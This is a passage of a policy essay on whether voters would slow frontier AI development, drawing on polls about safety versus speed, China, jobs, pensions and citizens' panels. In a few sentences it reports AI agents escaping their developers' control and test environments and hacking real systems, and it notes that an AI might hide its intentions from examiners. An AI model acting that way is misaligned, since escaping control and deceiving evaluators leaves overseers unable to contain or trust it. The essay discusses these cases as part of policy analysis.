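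Share ownership is also very uneven. About 42% of households own no shares, according to *On the data center backlash*, by the blogger peterghrong, even though US households as a whole hold more than two-fifths of their financial assets in shares. That is the highest proportion in 70 years of data, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Households Hold More Than 40% of Financial Assets in Stocks* (2026). The economist Servaas Storm told Salon (2026) that the richest Americans get most of the gain from AI, through shares and high salaries in technology and finance.

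People without shares would be hurt too. Bivens, in *Too many thoughts on AI driven spending*, estimates that if share prices fell by a quarter, to a more normal level relative to profits, households would be $10 trillion poorer and would spend about $200 billion less a year. Some of that spending pays the wages of people who own no shares. But their loss would be indirect and hard to trace to a law about AI, whereas savers would see theirs on a quarterly statement.

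Many savers may not have noticed that a pause in AI development could shrink their pensions. FitzGerald cites a CNBC survey from around the November 2026 elections in which 52% of voters favoured pausing advanced AI until Congress sets safety rules. A campaign against such a pause would probably emphasise pension losses from the start.

### Builders and county budgets

Krugman (2026), in *One More Reason Americans Hate AI*, argues that most voters have little to lose because the boom has created hardly any jobs. Buildings and power account for only about a third of the cost of a large AI site, most of the computing hardware is imported, and employment in the industry category that includes data centres has fallen since late 2022. Smith (2026), in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, replies that construction employment has risen over the same period, especially in the trades that data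 centres need, and that builders' real wages are up.

Both can be right, because building a data centre takes many more people than running one. Salon reports that Meta's site in Louisiana employs 5,000 builders and will employ 500 people once finished. The electricians and pipefitters who move from site to site would lose the most from a halt. They would have trouble finding other work, because spending on non-residential construction other than data centres and power fell 13% in a year, by Furman's figures. These workers are easy to organise and hard for a politician to ignore, but there are few of them.

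A county that pays for schools with taxes on data centres has good reason to oppose a slowdown, especially if it taxes the computers inside, because that revenue shrinks as the machines age unless the owner replaces them. *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI* also finds that data centres raised county employment and payroll, using terrain and the location of older fibre-optic lines to separate their effect from the advantages of places that were already prosperous. But a slowdown wouldn't close the existing centres, and some counties gave away much of the revenue to attract them, including hundreds of millions of dollars in the deals that peterghrong criticises.

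Local dependence has not been enough to protect construction so far. Smith's August post reports that New York paused new data centres in July 2026 and that Texas, the usual alternative for developers shut out of other states, followed in August. As Smith notes, a few state bans wouldn't slow AI itself, so a state can satisfy its voters, even though this hurts its own builders, while frontier development continues. That leaves open whether Americans would accept a national ban that did slow it.

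### China and trust in the president

Voters would not see a lost military lead in their pay, so they would have to take somebody's word for it. A president has intelligence about Chinese models and weapons that voters can't check, which gives whoever holds the office an advantage in an argument about security. An opposition party that campaigned for a slowdown would risk being called weak on China, and if it won, intelligence briefings might change its leaders' minds.

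But Americans don't seem ready to defer to the present administration about AI. In a September 2026 *Wall Street Journal* poll that Krugman cites, only 7% trusted President Trump's leadership in regulating it, and only 28% wanted the technology to move full speed ahead. Deference could also favour a slowdown. A president who said a new model was too dangerous to release could use export controls again, as in June 2026, and voters couldn't check that claim either.

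### New technologies and daily use

Some writers expect Americans to accept AI because they accepted nearly all earlier technologies. An Asia Times article defending AI (2025) lists the internet, the computer, television, air travel, the car and industrial automation as technologies that Americans largely embraced. The article suggests that policymakers keep supporting AI because it supports the stock market and the economy.

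The same article concedes that few technologies have met as much fear and hatred as generative AI. Smith's August post cites a Gallup poll in which 71% of Americans opposed data centres in their area, whereas opposition to local nuclear plants never went above 63%. Consumer demand drove the development of cars and televisions, but much of the spending on frontier AI comes from companies and investors who expect demand that doesn't exist yet.

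People who say they distrust AI may still use it, and Carollo and colleagues report that consumers are taking it up quickly. Someone who relies on a chatbot for work or medical questions would resent losing it, but slowing the frontier would mostly delay models that nobody has used yet. Today's chatbot would still work, perhaps with more chips to run it. People would notice a ban on building data centres more, because growing demand for a fixed supply of computing would raise prices or tighten limits on use. Voters who use AI daily should therefore resist a construction ban more than a limit on training.

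### What publics have paid for safety

The lockdowns of 2020 are the best evidence that voters will accept large economic losses for safety. US unemployment reached nearly 15% that April. In a Pew Research Center survey that month, 66% of Americans worried more that states would lift restrictions on public life too quickly, and 32% worried more that states would not lift them quickly enough (*Most Americans Say Trump Was Too Slow in Initial Response to Coronavirus Threat*, 2020). New Zealand had one of the strictest lockdowns in the world, and in October its voters re-elected the government that had imposed it, with about half the vote. The half a point of growth lost in Furman's simulation is very small by comparison.

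But the virus was killing people every day, and anyone could follow the death count. Governments also replaced much of the lost income, and most people expected the restrictions to last for months. An AI slowdown might last for years, against a danger that many voters have only read about. Support for the lockdowns therefore doesn't show that voters would accept restrictions before they could see any harm, though they may wish afterwards that more had been done to protect them. Gilens and colleagues found that even among Trump voters and people with little trust in government, a majority said the government should have spent more before Covid to prepare for a pandemic like it.

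A serious AI accident could make the danger visible in the same way. Martin attributes part of the shift in American opinion in 2026 to an incident that summer, in which OpenAI lost control of a group of AI agents and they broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Nobody died, but the alarm still led rival companies to call jointly for restraint. Fear of voters now discourages governments from slowing AI development, but after a worse accident the same voters might punish a government that had refused to slow down. Healy and Malhotra cite earlier research in which voters punished governing parties even for droughts and floods.

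## The case that voters would change the rules more than the speed

Voters may not see the choice as one between a faster and a slower frontier. A law can require safety tests, make developers pay for damage or protect workers without much delaying the next model. People who hold this third view expect democratic control to produce many such rules and to slow the frontier only as a by-product. In June 2026, likely US voters preferred mandatory safety standards to a ban on more powerful AI by 66% to 21%, according to the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026).

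Legislators have their own reasons to choose rules over a pause. Leicht, in *Press Play To Continue*, points out that a pause appeals mainly to the populist left and right, whose joint proposals rarely become law. A moderate who condemns the pause can easily show that their own bill isn't against growth. Some companies would accept rules too. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), but wants a law that requires testing and slows development enough to make it safe.

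### Which rules delay what

Some rules set the schedule back once, delaying every model by the same amount, while others add to the delay with each new model.

| Rule | What it slows directly | Delay to the most capable models |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before public release | Release | Happens once, and only for the public |
| Testing before a developer uses its own model for research | Research | Accumulates |
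| Liability for damage | Risky releases | Mostly happens once |
| Local vetoes on data centres | Supply of computing | Happens once if computing gets dearer, accumulates if its growth slows |
| Worker protections | Adoption by employers | Small at first, and accumulates only if investment falls |

Suppose a developer finishes a model every four months and an agency takes a month to test each one. If the developer can build the next model during the test, every model reaches the public a month late. If the developer has to wait for the result before starting the next model, each model takes five months, and the sixth arrives six months late.

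US federal testing has so far applied to releases. An executive order in June 2026 set up voluntary vetting for up to 30 days before a model's public release, as O'Brien (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*. That month OpenAI agreed to offer its GPT-5.6 Sol model only to customers the administration approved. Like the export order against Anthropic, this did not restrict training. The White House finalised its testing framework in August without publishing it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

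Amodei proposes barring developers from using a much more capable model to improve future models for 60 to 90 days after finishing it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that such a rule, starting in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are medians of very wide ranges. The delay grows between the two milestones, but not by a full waiting period for every model, probably because researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait.

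A short delay that is repeated can slow AI development more than a longer one that happens once. In November 2026 Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling this "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Because research continues during the pause, Lifland estimates that it delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though that may be slightly too low. Both can be right, since Anthropic could lose its lead in six weeks without much change in when the industry reaches a given level of capability. Anthropic will also try waiting two weeks before it uses a new model to train others. If it did this with each new model while AI took over its research, Lifland expects delays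 of about two weeks to the first milestone and four weeks to the second.

Under liability, a developer still decides for itself whether a risk is worth taking. In the earlier example of an early release, liability alone wouldn't change the developer's decision, because a disaster would already cost the company everything it owned. Compulsory insurance could change it, but only if the policy covered about $3.8 trillion, far more than any insurer could pay. Liability should therefore discourage harms a company can afford to pay for, such as a costly hacking spree, much better than it discourages catastrophes.

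If liability makes a developer hold a model back for more tests, the delay happens once, unless the developer also stops using the model internally. It might have to stop if the law covered damage from unreleased models. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that models from several companies escaped internal test environments in the summer of 2026 and in some cases hacked real systems. A release test would not prevent an escape like that, but a broad enough liability law would make the company pay for it.

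Local vetoes force developers to build in more expensive places or pay more for the sites that remain. If this raised the price of computing by 20%, a developer whose training compute was growing fivefold a year would face a one-time delay of about six weeks. The delay would grow only if vetoes kept spreading and slowed the growth of computing. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models progress by the length of the tasks AI can complete, measured in human working time. In the model, halving the growth rate of computing also halves the growth rate of task length, so after four years AI would be where it would otherwise have been after two. But the model assumes that AI can't improve itself rapidly without more computing. If it can, vetoes would matter much less.

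Slow approvals can have a similar effect through finance. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts that investors will pay for some computing, see what the resulting products earn, and then decide whether to pay for more. If every site takes six months longer to approve, the delays add up with each round of investment. Developers that plan several sites at once would avoid much of this delay. Vetoes may also be less common if data centres come with safety rules. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, support for a local ban fell from 57% to 38% when voters could choose to allow data centres with safety rules instead. Scarce computing also favours whoever can pay most for it, which may be one reason the Jacobin article against moratoria predicts that moratoria would concentrate wealth further.

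Worker protections, such as long notice periods or compulsory retraining, make it slower or more expensive for an employer to replace people with AI, but they don't stop a developer from training a better model. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* proposes a tax on the use of powerful AI to limit mass unemployment, and a separate cap on research computing to limit sudden dangers such as AI that escapes control. The tax could still slow the frontier after some years if disappointing sales made investors less willing to pay for the next data centre.

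### What voters object to and what makes models dangerous

Voters complain about electricity bills, water use, lost jobs and harm to children. But the danger of a frontier model depends on what it can do and whether anyone can control it, even before the company sells it. Democratic pressure could therefore slow useful products without affecting training that the public never sees. A legislature might ban companion chatbots for children, make data centres pay for their own power lines, and require six months' notice of layoffs caused by AI. A developer could obey all three laws and still use its best model to help build a more dangerous one.

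Leicht expects this sort of result from a broad coalition against AI. Groups that care about jobs or the environment have bigger lobbies than people who fear catastrophe, so if the bill's drafters have to drop something, they will probably drop the limits on internal development. Campaigners would get "deployment frictions", meaning obstacles to putting AI to use.

Rules written to slow the frontier look very different. *How to pace the US frontier*, from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group where Lifland works, suggests making developers use at least 70% of their computing for outside customers and 25% for safety research that they mostly publish. That leaves 5% for making models more capable. OpenAI used roughly half of its computing for research and training in 2025, so such a rule could cut that work by about nine-tenths. It would also leave more chips for chatbots, which is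 not what people angry about AI are asking for. The group also suggests letting developers use only models that are at least nine months old for AI research, a rule most voters would never notice.

Rules that voters favor might even speed up research for a while. Suppose OpenAI used half its computing for research and half to serve customers. If new rules reduced customers' use by a fifth, a tenth of the company's computing would be free, and moving it to research would increase research computing by a fifth. Eventually the lost revenue should make new chips harder to finance, so this effect matters most in the first year or two.

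But voters don't have to think of the right rule themselves. By Johnson's account, a voter backlash against AI helped define a midterm election. Less than a month after that election, Amodei proposed risk assessments whenever a developer starts training a frontier model or using one internally, and government power to block either. Anger about electricity bills could get a law onto the agenda, and people who understand how developers work could decide what goes in it. But those people might come from the companies and have an interest in keeping the limits mild.

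### Rules that become a halt

Rules could also slow AI far more than voters intended. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (Barnett, 2023), an essay for the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the chance of an indefinite pause at 10–50%. Barnett defines this as legal restrictions with no fixed end date that hold back advanced AI for more than ten years, compared with leaving developers alone. The range is Barnett's personal judgement and doesn't come from a model.

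Barnett describes three ways a halt could happen. Governments might ban advanced AI outright, as many have banned human cloning. They might extend a temporary pause, as Germany did after its three-month nuclear moratorium in 2011. Or they might regulate AI so strictly that nobody could build it, much as US nuclear capacity has hardly grown since 1990 even though new plants are legal. The third matters most here because voters who asked only for safety could end up with a halt.

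A testing law's effect on speed could depend on its wording. A law that requires a developer to pass a list of tests causes a limited delay, but one that requires proof of safety may never let a model through. Barnett doubted that anybody could supply such proof within decades, because an AI might hide its intentions even under close examination. A long halt might also be hard to end. Chips and research methods would improve in the meantime, so lifting the restrictions could cause a sudden jump in capability, and fear of that jump would be a reason to keep them. But according to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, rapid catch-up happens only if progress can largely return to its old path and either the restriction ends suddenly or developers evade it. A government could therefore reduce the jump by relaxing the limits gradually.

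Rules could slow AI development even if nobody wants a halt. Clare's *Pausing AI might be good policy, but it's bad politics* (2023) compares AI rules to housing disputes, where opponents ask only that new homes be affordable, attractive and harmless to wildlife. Each demand is hard to argue with, but together they can stop construction. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* argues that regulation usually prevents bad things but also prevents good ones.

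Barnett thought a halt lasting more than a few decades would probably require a world government and a police state, because AI would keep getting cheaper to build and any country that broke the halt could become immensely rich. Barnett therefore preferred compulsory liability insurance and licences for deploying powerful AI, both of which fit the third view well.

Commenters on the essay disputed the danger more than the logic. One thought global totalitarianism extremely unlikely, because people and states would almost certainly give up the pause first. Barnett answered that about a quarter of the world's population already lives in closed autocracies. His figure shows that such governments are common, but not that voters in a democracy would choose one to keep AI out. Another commenter wanted lasting restrictions on dangerous systems but would allow particular kinds of AI once experts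 knew how to make them safe, rather than stopping all AI until all of it was safe.

The first reply seems right about a police state under democratic control, because voters who missed the benefits of AI could elect a government that ended the halt long before enforcing it required a police state. But a halt of ten or fifteen years is easier to imagine, because ordinary licensing rules could be enough to enforce it, and people might not care about models they had never used.

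### Which brakes a majority may apply

Masley, who criticizes local votes on what a town may build, distinguishes two ideas of democracy that bear on which rules a majority should impose. Under "pluralist" democracy, people with very different values share control of the government without forcing one way of life on everyone. Under "homogenizing" democracy, the aim is to find the values that good people supposedly share and make everyone else live by them.

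Masley thinks people who say that nobody asked for data centres lean towards the second idea, because they leave out everyone who uses chatbots. Masley imagines a product that a quarter of people like, half hate and the rest don't care about, and says banning it on those numbers would be obviously wrong. Opponents can answer that data centres harm neighbours who never use AI. Masley replies that these harms seem no greater than those of any ordinary industry, and that many of the worst stories don't hold up when checked. If Masley is right about the harms, ordinary limits on noise and water use would deal with them better than a veto.

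But Masley thinks citizens "would hit the brakes" on AI's largest dangers if they could. Masley thinks people should have a say in whether their neighbours can have nuclear weapons, and that they may likewise demand that technology not make extremely powerful weapons easy to get. Masley also worries that AI could concentrate wealth in a few companies and make ordinary workers less necessary, which would give powerful people less reason to respect voters.

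Under Masley's principle, a majority has a stronger claim to restrict secret training of a dangerous model than to ban a chatbot it dislikes. If the mismatch objection is right, voters would do the reverse. One of Masley's readers doubts that ordinary voters accept the distinction, since people readily say that fast food should be banned. The principle is therefore less useful for predicting how voters would use democratic control than for judging how they should use it.

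### Telling the three views apart

The time between a developer's first internal use of a model and its public release would better show whether voters had slowed the frontier than release dates alone, since every kind of rule that voters might want could delay releases. If voters changed only the rules, this gap should widen while developers kept finishing new models as quickly as before, whereas a slower frontier should also delay when new models are first used internally. Auditors would have to record the dates of first internal use, because outsiders can't see models before release.

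The third view and the view that voters would press on both predict a fast frontier, but they differ on what would happen to a law that slowed it. If voters press on once delay hurts them, a limit on training should pass and then weaken after a bad year for jobs or pensions. If voters mainly want rules, the limit should fail or shrink before it passes, while testing and liability laws survive the same bad year. Congress might take up Amodei's proposals and require tests before release but drop the 60-to-90-day wait before research use. If it did so while the economy was doing well and before delay had hurt any voters, that would be evidence for the third view.

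## What surveys find when caution is given a price

Pollsters have already put rough versions of that choice to Americans. Most of their questions ask whether people want caution without mentioning any drawback. A few are trade-off questions, which name a drawback of an option and ask whether the respondent still wants it. If voters would choose to continue AI development once delay hurt them, support for caution should fall when a question names a drawback. If voters mainly want rules, they should prefer rules to a halt even when the question names no drawback to either.

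### Opinion without a price

Labow reports that 64% of US adults think AI is developing too fast and only 8% think it is developing too slowly. Most Democrats (76%) and most Republicans (54%) said too fast. The figures come from interviews with 2,140 adults on September 24–28, 2026, and have a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. The research organisation NORC drew the sample from a probability panel, whose members it picks at random rather than accepting volunteers.

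Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) has almost the same figure for February, 63%. In Pew's survey, 19% said the pace was about right and 16% weren't sure. In NORC's poll, 27% said the pace was about right and hardly anybody was unsure, according to Ortutay and Sanders. People without a firm view seem to say the pace is fine when they have to choose, so they probably don't account for much of the "too fast" majority.

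Between the two polls, OpenAI lost control of a group of AI agents and several company heads called for a slowdown, yet the share of respondents saying "too fast" rose only one point. This is weak evidence that an accident without deaths changes few minds about speed. The incident may still have made people who already wanted a slower pace care more about the issue.

Polls on regulation find similar majorities. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, 65% of Americans think the government has done too little to regulate AI. In *Trump and AI* (2026), a September survey of 1,007 likely voters, 76% put safety first and 12% innovation. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) found that 71% of registered voters prefer candidates who support stricter AI guardrails, meaning binding safety rules that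 let development continue. But voters with that preference can still choose a candidate based on health care or the cost of living.

Respondents in these polls can support several goals without choosing between them. Ortutay and Sanders report that about 80% of adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Most also said growing the economy was highly important. Nobody asked them which of these goals they would give up if a slowdown forced a choice.

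Support for a slowdown may also depend on who would run it. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed a nationally representative US survey from 2023. People who trusted the government more were more likely to support both slowing AI and banning advanced kinds, as were people who saw more risk in AI. Those who trusted AI companies were less supportive. These are only correlations, but they suggest that some people who want AI to slow down might oppose a law that gave this government, or the next one, the power to slow it. In Labow's figures, only 31% of adults approved of President Trump's handling of AI, and 39% trusted neither party to handle it well.

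### Standards, a ban or no regulation

The AI Policy Institute's survey of 1,007 likely voters in June 2026 made respondents choose between two stated options. One option was mandatory safety and security standards, including measures to stop people from using AI to make biological weapons and to stop AI from escaping human control. Another was a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe. The third was no regulation, with users responsible for anything illegal they did with AI.

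| Winning option | Losing option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards, 78% | No regulation, 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory standards, 66% | Temporary ban, 21% | 13% |
| Temporary ban, 63% | No regulation, 17% | 20% |

Voters put standards first, the ban second and no regulation last. At least four in ten (63% minus 21%) would back the ban over no regulation but not over standards. Whether the public slows the frontier could depend on which options politicians offer these voters. If Congress blocked every safety bill and a ban were the only proposal left, most voters would probably back it, but adding a standards bill would cut support for the ban by about two-thirds. A developer that wants to keep building therefore has good reason to support moderate rules, because fighting all rules risks leaving a ban as the only proposal.

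This ordering is the best polling evidence that voters would change the rules more than the speed. But the survey doesn't show how much delay voters would accept as part of the standards. Strict standards, like any law that requires proof of safety, could stop the next model as surely as the ban would, and some voters may want that. In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can show they control it, which is not very different from the ban that only 21% chose over standards.

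Part of this gap must come from the question format, since people tend to agree with a reasonable-sounding statement when offered no alternative. Respondents may also have thought that the standards already included such a condition, or they may distinguish AI smarter than humans from AI slightly better than today's. Pollsters could have followed up by asking those who chose standards whether they would keep them if the next model failed the tests for two years.

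The no-regulation option also didn't match US policy in June 2026, when the government set up voluntary testing before release and some states had their own laws. The institute's question about required and voluntary government review is closer to the real choice. Respondents preferred required review by 65% to 22%. That 43-point margin is still large, but smaller than the 70 points by which they preferred standards to no regulation.

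The AI Policy Institute, which advocates caution, recruited respondents from opt-in web panels. It weighted the answers by sex, race, education, age and 2024 vote, and gave less weight to people who failed attention checks. Weighting can't fully correct for differences between people who sign up for such panels and people who don't. Those differences seem unlikely to reverse a 78–8 result, but they could easily move a closer one by several points.

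### When the price is slower development

Gallup asked adults to choose between AI rules and faster development in a survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that wants the United States to stay ahead in technology. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80% of adults, including 79% of Republicans, wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Only 9% of adults wanted the fastest possible development at the expense of those rules. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) dates the result to September 2025 in a memo on AI polling.

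This is weaker evidence than it looks that people would still support caution if it meant slower development, because those who think AI is moving too fast would welcome the slower pace. Suppose 64% of adults already thought AI was moving too fast in 2025, and all of them chose the rules. Then another 16% of adults chose the rules although they didn't want a slower pace, which is a little under half of the 36% for whom slower development was a real drawback.

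The word "maintain" probably raised support for the rules too, since it implies that they already exist and that removing them would be a change. Gallup didn't ask which rules people had in mind. Someone thinking of passwords and medical records could choose "safety and data security" without wanting to delay frontier models.

A delayed breakthrough is closer to a real sacrifice. In Axios' *Americans to business* (2025), 77% wanted companies to create AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs. The other 23% wanted AI developed quickly, even if companies made mistakes along the way. Each option included a drawback, which is fairer than including one in only one option. The two shares add up to 100%, so nobody counted as unsure, which may be one reason more people chose speed than in Gallup's survey. But "get it right the first time" is an attractive phrase,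 and "breakthroughs" is vague. A respondent who pictured a better phone assistant arriving a year late might have answered differently if the question had been about a cancer drug.

Surveys can also explain the drawbacks of a proposal before asking for a decision. The Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes a survey of 1,202 adults that did this in July and August 2025. Researchers at the University of Maryland gave respondents a briefing and the strongest arguments they could find for and against each proposal, after experts from both sides had checked them. One proposal would make AI programs pass a government test before they could help decide things like who gets a job, a loan or medical care. Majorities of 59–69% found the arguments against such regulation convincing, including the argument that so much caution would hurt innovation.

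Yet Voice of the People's *Artificial Intelligence*, which describes the same surveys, reports that the arguments in favour convinced more people, in both parties. Many respondents must have found both sides convincing. This counts against the idea that Americans want caution only because nobody has told them it could hold back innovation. But the proposal concerned software that makes decisions about people, such as hiring programs, and the country gives up much less by testing those than by delaying its best models.

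### When the price is the lead over China

Americans care about leading in AI, but how much they appear to care depends on how pollsters ask. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72% of 2,000 adults rated the importance of US leadership at 6 or more on a scale from 0 to 10. The researchers concluded that the public shares the government's view of AI as a race the US must win. But in Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), only 43% called US leadership extremely or very important, while 34% called it somewhat important and 22% not too important or not at all.

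RAND's and Pew's results are closer than they look, because RAND's 72% includes scores as low as 6 out of 10. If only scores of 9 and 10 count, RAND's figure falls to 44%, close to Pew's 43%. If "somewhat important" counts, Pew's figure rises to 77%, close to RAND's 72% and to the 79% in Gallup's survey who thought it important for the United States to have the more advanced AI. So about three-quarters of Americans want their country to lead, and a little under half feel strongly about it. Ortutay and Sanders also report that slightly fewer than half thought competing with China was highly important.

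None of these questions described a loss of safety, so the answers don't contradict the polls in which majorities wanted caution. In Gallup's survey, 79% wanted their country to lead in AI and 80% wanted to keep the rules even if development slowed, so at least 59% wanted both. Vigers and Lall treat this as a preference for safety over speed. It could equally mean that most people didn't expect the rules to make the country lose its lead.

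People might value US leadership in AI more as they become familiar with the technology. RAND found that people who were more familiar with AI rated US leadership as more important, even after controlling for sex, age and education. Familiarity is growing. Gallup (2026) found that 68% of adults called themselves very or somewhat knowledgeable about AI, up from 60% a year earlier. But the link may exist because enthusiasts learn more about AI, in which case greater familiarity wouldn't change people's views.

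Many voters also don't believe the United States has a lead to lose. In Pew's June 2026 survey, only 12% thought it was ahead of China in AI, while 36% thought China was ahead, 18% thought they were equal and 33% weren't sure. Someone who thinks China is ahead may assume the lead is already lost, or may think a slowdown is even riskier for a country in second place. A question that mentions losing the lead therefore doesn't present everyone with the same tradeoff.

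*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter AI rules even if China might take the lead. The polling company Change Research surveyed them in April 2026. More Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it, even when the question mentioned China. Swartz doesn't give the size of the majority. A March 2025 survey had a similar result when the stated drawback was that American companies would be less competitive abroad. A majority in that survey also wanted to preserve the American lead and slow China's progress, so these voters cared about what they were giving up.

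The Politico Poll of September 2026 found less support for caution. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, reports that 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Yet respondents were "split" on whether it was acceptable to slow down to reduce that risk and perhaps fall behind. Goddard gives no percentages for the split. Trump's voters were especially keen to stay ahead of other countries.

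Another question in the same poll asked respondents to choose between pausing AI development and continuing it for the sake of its potential benefits. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reports that 48% agreed that AI was now advanced enough that development should pause. Harris voters preferred a pause by 58% to 28%, while Trump voters were almost evenly divided, at 44% to 40%. Since 63% of respondents saw a real possibility of extinction and 48% wanted a pause, at least 15% saw that possibility but didn't choose a pause.

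That combination can be rational. Someone might think a pause would fail, that China would build the dangerous system anyway, or that a small chance of extinction is worth a large benefit. But it still means a campaign for a slowdown can't count on support from everyone who fears AI.

The Change Research and Politico results may differ because one question was about stricter rules and the other was about slowing down. Stricter rules sound like a safety measure that might also lose the lead, whereas a slowdown makes that loss more obvious. The samples and months differ too, and by September voters had heard company heads ask for a slowdown and Trump argue against one. If the wording is the main reason, a law with the same effect on the frontier would be more popular if it were described as a safety law than as a slowdown law.

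### What mentioning China does

An older poll measured how the issue of China affected views on AI development within one group of respondents. America's New Majority Project's *Rapid Development of AI Technology & the Chinese Threat* reports the May 2024 survey of 2,000 registered voters, conducted with Gingrich 360, a company of former Republican House Speaker Newt Gingrich. At the start, 66% preferred policies that limit AI development, and 19% preferred to let Americans develop it as quickly as possible.

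The interviewers then told respondents that slowing AI at home could let China and its Communist Party lead the world in AI, and asked which was the greater risk. 43% chose China leading, and 36% chose rapid development at home. The interviewers also asked how far respondents trusted the Chinese Communist Party to obey an international agreement to limit AI. When they repeated the original question, support for limits had fallen to 50% and support for maximum speed had risen to 33%.

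The move towards speed was 14 points, which the project describes as 14% of Americans changing their opinion. That is the net change, so more than 14% may have moved towards speed if others moved the other way. Support for maximum speed rose almost as much among Democrats, from 24% to 36%, as among Republicans, from 19% to 35%. The argument about China was thus effective with both parties in 2024, though in 2026 Republicans care more than Democrats about leading.

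Two weaknesses make the shift look larger than it would be in ordinary politics. Just before answering again, respondents heard only reasons to fear China, and some may have guessed what the pollster hoped to hear. No comparison group answered the question twice without hearing about China, so it's unclear how many people would have changed their answers anyway. Even after the shift, respondents favored limits by 17 points.

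The AI Policy Institute got a very different result the following month. TIME reported that 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred a careful, controlled approach over racing ahead to compete with China. The question described the careful approach as one that prevents the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States. Fear of China was therefore partly a reason for caution in this survey, whereas it was a reason for speed in the conservative project's survey. A politician who wanted to slow the frontier could use that fear to argue for caution, especially about models that China might steal or copy.

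If rival countries agreed to slow down together, caution would in principle no longer mean falling behind. But in the 2024 survey, 74% of respondents had no trust in the Chinese Communist Party to keep to an agreement, and only 18% had any. Voters who expect China to cheat will probably think a treaty still means falling behind, unless they believe inspectors could catch the cheating.

### What people think after deliberating

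Respondents may never have thought about these trade-offs before being asked. Deliberation is meant to help. In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a random sample, give its members balanced information, let them question experts and talk in small groups, and then survey them again. Some citizens' panels (or citizens' assemblies) also survey their members before and after they deliberate.

The clearest before-and-after figures come from Belgium, which brought together 60 people chosen by lot for three weekends in early 2024. Organisers gave them the same questionnaire at the start and the end, with answers from 1 (completely disagree) to 5 (completely agree). The Belgian Presidency of the Council of the EU (2024) gives the averages in *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU*.

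| Statement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| I trust artificial intelligence | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| The development of AI worries me | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| AI is a threat to employment | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| AI has many useful applications | 4.9 | 5.0 |

If voters reacted the same way, a more informed public would be less inclined to slow AI. But the panel was small and had no comparison group. Its members also rated AI's usefulness at 4.9 out of 5 on average at the start, which suggests that people who liked the subject were more willing to give up three weekends. The experts the organisers consulted included Microsoft employees, and another Microsoft employee sat on the oversight committee with academics and public officials. The Belgian Presidency itself warns against generalising from the figures.

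The panel still wanted rules after its worries had eased. It asked that AI help workers without replacing them, that humans remain involved in decisions, and that the EU lead on global agreements. It also objected to the power of a few companies and considered a robot tax to pay for training. It did not call for slower AI in any of its nine main messages, and in one it asked the EU to invest ambitiously. This fits the view that voters would change the rules more than the speed, although the Belgians were thinking about catching up with American companies, not about holding back their own as Americans would be.

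Participants in a citizens' assembly at EPFL (2025), a Swiss university, called AI a good servant and a bad master, and wanted limits on its ability to make decisions by itself. A developer could meet that demand by changing how it builds and sells AI agents, without delaying the training of its next model.

Deliberation may also bring the views of people who use AI and people who don't closer together. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) worked with Meta to hold a forum on chatbots with participants from several countries. Opinions changed substantially on some questions, and the gaps between users and non-users generally narrowed because both groups moved. Before the forum, for instance, non-users were much less willing to let chatbots be offensive. In a debate about slowing AI, non-users might come to see what users would lose from a delay, while users might take the risks more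 seriously. It is hard to say which group would move further.

Stanford has since run two forums that included Americans, but neither was about how fast the frontier should move. Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute describes a November 2025 forum in which 503 people from the United States and India discussed how companies should develop and deploy AI agents. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 forum on a Colorado law about algorithms that make decisions on jobs, health care and housing. It had 202 participants from across the country and a control group of 273 people who didn't deliberate, plus smaller groups from Colorado. With the control group, researchers can separate the effect of deliberating from whatever else changed people's minds that month, which they can't do with the Belgian figures. A forum with the same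 design could ask about a limit on training runs, with experts explaining both the danger and the limit's likely drawbacks.

### How far wording, sponsors and missing prices explain the disagreement

Wording explains most of the apparent conflict between these polls. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, support for the same temporary ban was 63% or 21%, depending only on the alternative offered. The sponsor, sampling method and dates were identical, so none of them explains the 42-point difference. The institute also asked about federal oversight in eight ways, and support ranged from 59% for national-security testing to 78% for setting standards rather than having no regulation.

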